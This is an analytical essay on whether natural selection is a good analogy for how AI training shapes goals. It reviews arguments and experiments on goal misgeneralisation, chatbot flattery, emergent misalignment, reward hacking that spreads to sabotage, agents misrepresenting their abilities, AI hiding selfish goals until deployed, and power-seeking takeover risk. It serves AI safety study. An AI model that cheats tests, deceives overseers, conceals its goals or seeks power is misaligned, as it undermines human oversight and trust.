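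The fifth step is only that an AI "may" have such drives. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the much stronger conclusion that a superintelligence produced by current methods would probably pursue something pointless by human standards, with human extinction as a side effect. Their conclusion follows only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that made human drives diverge from reproduction, or if there is some other reason to expect the same result.

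### Does training resemble evolution?

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts an inner algorithm, which plays the game. Byrnes says the comparison with evolution has three ingredients:

- People run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one.
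- The outer algorithm does most of the design, so people don't know how the inner one works.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer one still running.

He expects AGI to have at most two of them. Engineers did not invent aeroplanes by breeding flying machines over many generations, and people have written every important learning algorithm themselves. He thinks automated search is best for programs that need little computing power but are too complicated to write by hand, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rely on fairly simple principles. He prefers an analogy in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning.

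Language models are closer to the evolutionary picture than this suggests. Gradient descent largely designed their internal processes, which nobody fully understands, and they can answer questions after training has ended. Byrnes could reply that they still lack people's ability to keep learning from experience, which he thinks AGI will probably need. He doesn't offer his criticism as reassurance, and writes that he has no idea which way of building AGI would make it easier to keep safe.

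Quintin Pope is more optimistic. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its developers' methods of controlling its goals stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes that speed to a change in how much learning survived from one generation to the next. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but almost everything it has learned disappears when its owner dies. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not discard a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so they cannot get a similar jump by preserving more of what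 their systems learn.

Pope makes a related point about goals. Each human brain starts afresh and learns from its own experiences and rewards, so an ancient forager and a modern city dweller are like two separate training runs. Nobody was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a world with contraception, so comparing the two people does not show how one trained system behaves when its circumstances change. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI, and he sees nothing in evolution to suggest that an AI's goals will go badly wrong after training.

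*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's rule that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts about AI if it involved a well-understood mechanism that does not apply to AI. By that standard, people would have to discard most arguments from historical comparison. Pope's account of culture is too simple, because other animals also pass on knowledge. Young killer whales learn hunting techniques from their elders, but this has not led to rapid technological progress, so something else about humans must have mattered.

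Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, disputes the comparison of training with a lifetime. Under certain assumptions, evolution changes each trait, on average, in the direction that increases fitness, as gradient descent would. Buckman therefore compares training with evolution and regards what a model picks up from examples in a prompt as the closer equivalent of learning. The comparison also depends on how one describes the human side. Byrnes, answering the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), distinguishes people who think evolution mainly designed a way of learning from those, such as Steven Pinker, who think it designed much of the mind directly. He places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to Pinker.

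Even if Pope is right about lifetimes, genes still set up the brain's rewards, and rewards that suited foragers now produce adults who want things unrelated to leaving descendants. A developer who chooses an AI's rewards could likewise be surprised by what it learns to want.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that evolution had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Genes had no room for a complete guide to lying, so a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so an AI could learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

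*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to their book, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. A genome contains no concept of what people want from a dog, but a language model can represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, and developers can try to connect them to its behaviour. The reply compares training to dog breeding because developers choose both the environment and what to reward. It acknowledges that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace people with better owners, and that an AI could understand human welfare without caring about it. Since the same fact about gradient descent can support either conclusion, studying AI directly is a better way to find out which is right.

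### Experiments on what AI learns to want

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right end. They had rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but it had learned to go right. Squirrels similarly hoard nuts without planning for winter. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

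Flattery by chatbots is a more ambiguous case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this tendency to a squirrel's hoarding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* attributes it to the training objective instead, since a company that rewards a model for pleasing users should expect flattery. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right, because the ratings did reward flattery.

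In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. This hardly happened when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage other work. If the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

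These results support the conclusion that training can produce motives that developers did not intend, but they don't show that it usually does. Small changes to the training made a large difference, though the experimenters knew which problem they were trying to prevent. The results also don't closely match the comparison with dogs or the one with people, because breeding a dog to dig holes does not make it hostile to people, and a programmer who learns to write careless code doesn't normally start praising dictators.

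### Would competition make AI selfish?

Evolution could also affect the goals of AI more directly, if AI systems undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they will, and that the result will be selfish AI. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970 that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals. AI systems meet all three, because there are many versions and developers keep and copy the successful ones. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt whatever systems help them beat their rivals, and expects those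 systems to deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness, and a dog that attacks people rarely gets to reproduce. They think the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. They consider AI a domesticated technology because people still decide which systems to develop, copy and release. But they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI for killing.

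They also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it can fail in so many ways and it is hard to see how it works. The comparison with airlines is also weak because some of AI's faults are harder to notice than a plane crash. A person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may never see it as a fault, and may reward the company by coming back.

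An AI that understood how people select systems might hide its selfishness until it was in use. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how selection makes AI selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selfishness building up over generations. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because an AI with any unintended goal could have a reason to hide it.

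Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI that has "gone feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), distinguishes two similar cases. In "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domestication and going feral. The disagreement is mostly about how close the second case is, and Boudry thinks it is further away than Müller and his co-authors suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing affordable measures against serious harm. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over the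 reproduction of AI. This makes sense on either view, since Boudry and Friederich also think people must keep control of reproduction.

AI systems that design their successors are harder to classify. Boudry and Friederich argue that such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection would not be blind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) still predicts a form of evolution, because the traits of later systems will depend partly on which earlier ones succeed in designing and spreading descendants. The two views are compatible because a lineage that spreads faster becomes more common even if foresight changes which variants appear.

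Selection among AI systems can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour over complete selfishness. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), helping humans slows an AI's own reproduction but can strengthen people's ability to support AI systems, so the mixture can grow faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. Competition is more worrying where one system's gain is another's loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the examples of developers who select systems for outperforming others, and of systems that must compete for a limited resource.

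In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) directly tested selection among AI agents. They put 20 agents in a market, all running the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with different standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units for answering a difficult arithmetic problem. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones running altered copies of successful agents' instructions. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other did not penalize mistakes but charged agents for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. In a third condition without money, the experimenters removed agents at random.

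| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. This happened because selection favoured instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and the model calculates less accurately when it doesn't write out its working. The agents could not have been scheming, because they did not know the market's rules, had no memory and received no feedback.

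The experiment shows that selection can produce a harmful trait that no one wanted or rewarded. It does not show selection for dominance, and Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they knew went together. Any buyer who checked the answers would also have noticed the problem. Boudry and Friederich would call these agents domesticated, because people wrote the rules of the market, so the result mainly illustrates their warning that domestication is not the same as safety.

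Pilgrim and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. In another, a game about giving, cooperation increased over generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The outcome of selection therefore depends on the model as well as the rules.

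### Intelligence and the desire for power

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, humans have such drives because they evolved by natural selection, so there is no reason to expect them in a machine with a different origin. On this view, expecting a clever machine to want power treats it too much like an animal.

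The orthogonality thesis, in Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want to cure diseases or to cover the planet with paperclips. On this view, a more intelligent AI need not be more ambitious, which removes one reason for fear, or kinder, which removes a reason for hope.

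Not everyone accepts that a mind's intelligence leaves its values open. Chalmers noted in 2010 that this depends on an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that reason cannot determine what to value, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, a superintelligence might discover how it ought to behave and act accordingly. Few people would want to rely on that, since intelligent humans have done terrible things.

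The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training will produce. *The Selfish Machine* describes the assumption that intelligence and survival are separate in AI, "and so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". If they are separate, an AI could have the goals we choose, but we might not know how to give it those goals.

An AI might also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps it achieve the goal. Boudry and Friederich mention this idea, known as instrumental convergence, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. The idea challenges the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes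 it submissive, so it will not want to enslave or exterminate people. Even an AI that training had made submissive might find it useful to control a great deal of computing power if it had a long and difficult assignment. Omohundro's argument is much weaker for a system that only answers one question at a time, because it has little use for resources later.

### Using evolution for one question and not the other

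*What role should evolutionary analogies play* observes that people arguing about how fast AI will advance sometimes compare it to evolution and sometimes contrast it with evolution. There are good reasons to rely on evolution more for some questions than for others, so this isn't necessarily cherry-picking, though it can look that way.

Someone can consistently accept evolution as evidence about what engineered minds could do, but not about what goals they would have. Similarly, birds showed that flight was possible without giving any reason to expect aeroplanes to migrate. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty lets engineers use any method, so training doesn't have to resemble natural selection. A prediction about goals depends much more on the method, because minds with very different goals can behave in equally useful ways during training.

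Some arguments about capability rely on a similarity between evolution and gradient descent, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's point that neither requires an understanding of intelligence. Anyone who accepts that reasoning needs to explain why the similarity wouldn't also matter for goals. The explanation might be that developers choose what to reward, or that they can test and retrain a model, but it isn't enough to say that AI is not an animal.

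Conversely, someone could consistently think that human intelligence was an extraordinary accident, and so is little evidence about what engineers can do, but still learn from it how a mind's drives can differ from what selection favoured. The observation selection effect is also less of a problem for this inference about drives, because anyone who asks these questions must be intelligent but did not have to belong to a species that uses contraception. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from only one species.

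In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist defends the use of human evolution as the only example of an outer search that produced an inner general intelligence. If Chen and colleagues are right that some language models are generally intelligent, human evolution is no longer the only example. Researchers can also retrain a language model under different conditions and see what changes, which nobody can do with human evolution.

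### The premises a case for catastrophe needs

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for expecting catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI that plans and pursues goals, at an affordable cost | 65% |
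| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

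Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The evolutionary argument about capability bears only on the first premise, and it gives no reason to expect success by 2070. If it made that premise certain and left the others unchanged, the product would rise from about 5 to about 8 per cent.

The argument about goals bears on the third and fourth premises, so it could make a larger difference. Raising each to 90 per cent, with the first premise certain, would bring the total to about 25 per cent. But the fifth premise would still depend on how well people could detect and stop such a system. The human case offers little guidance on that, because natural selection had no way to detect that people had started using contraception, or to stop them.
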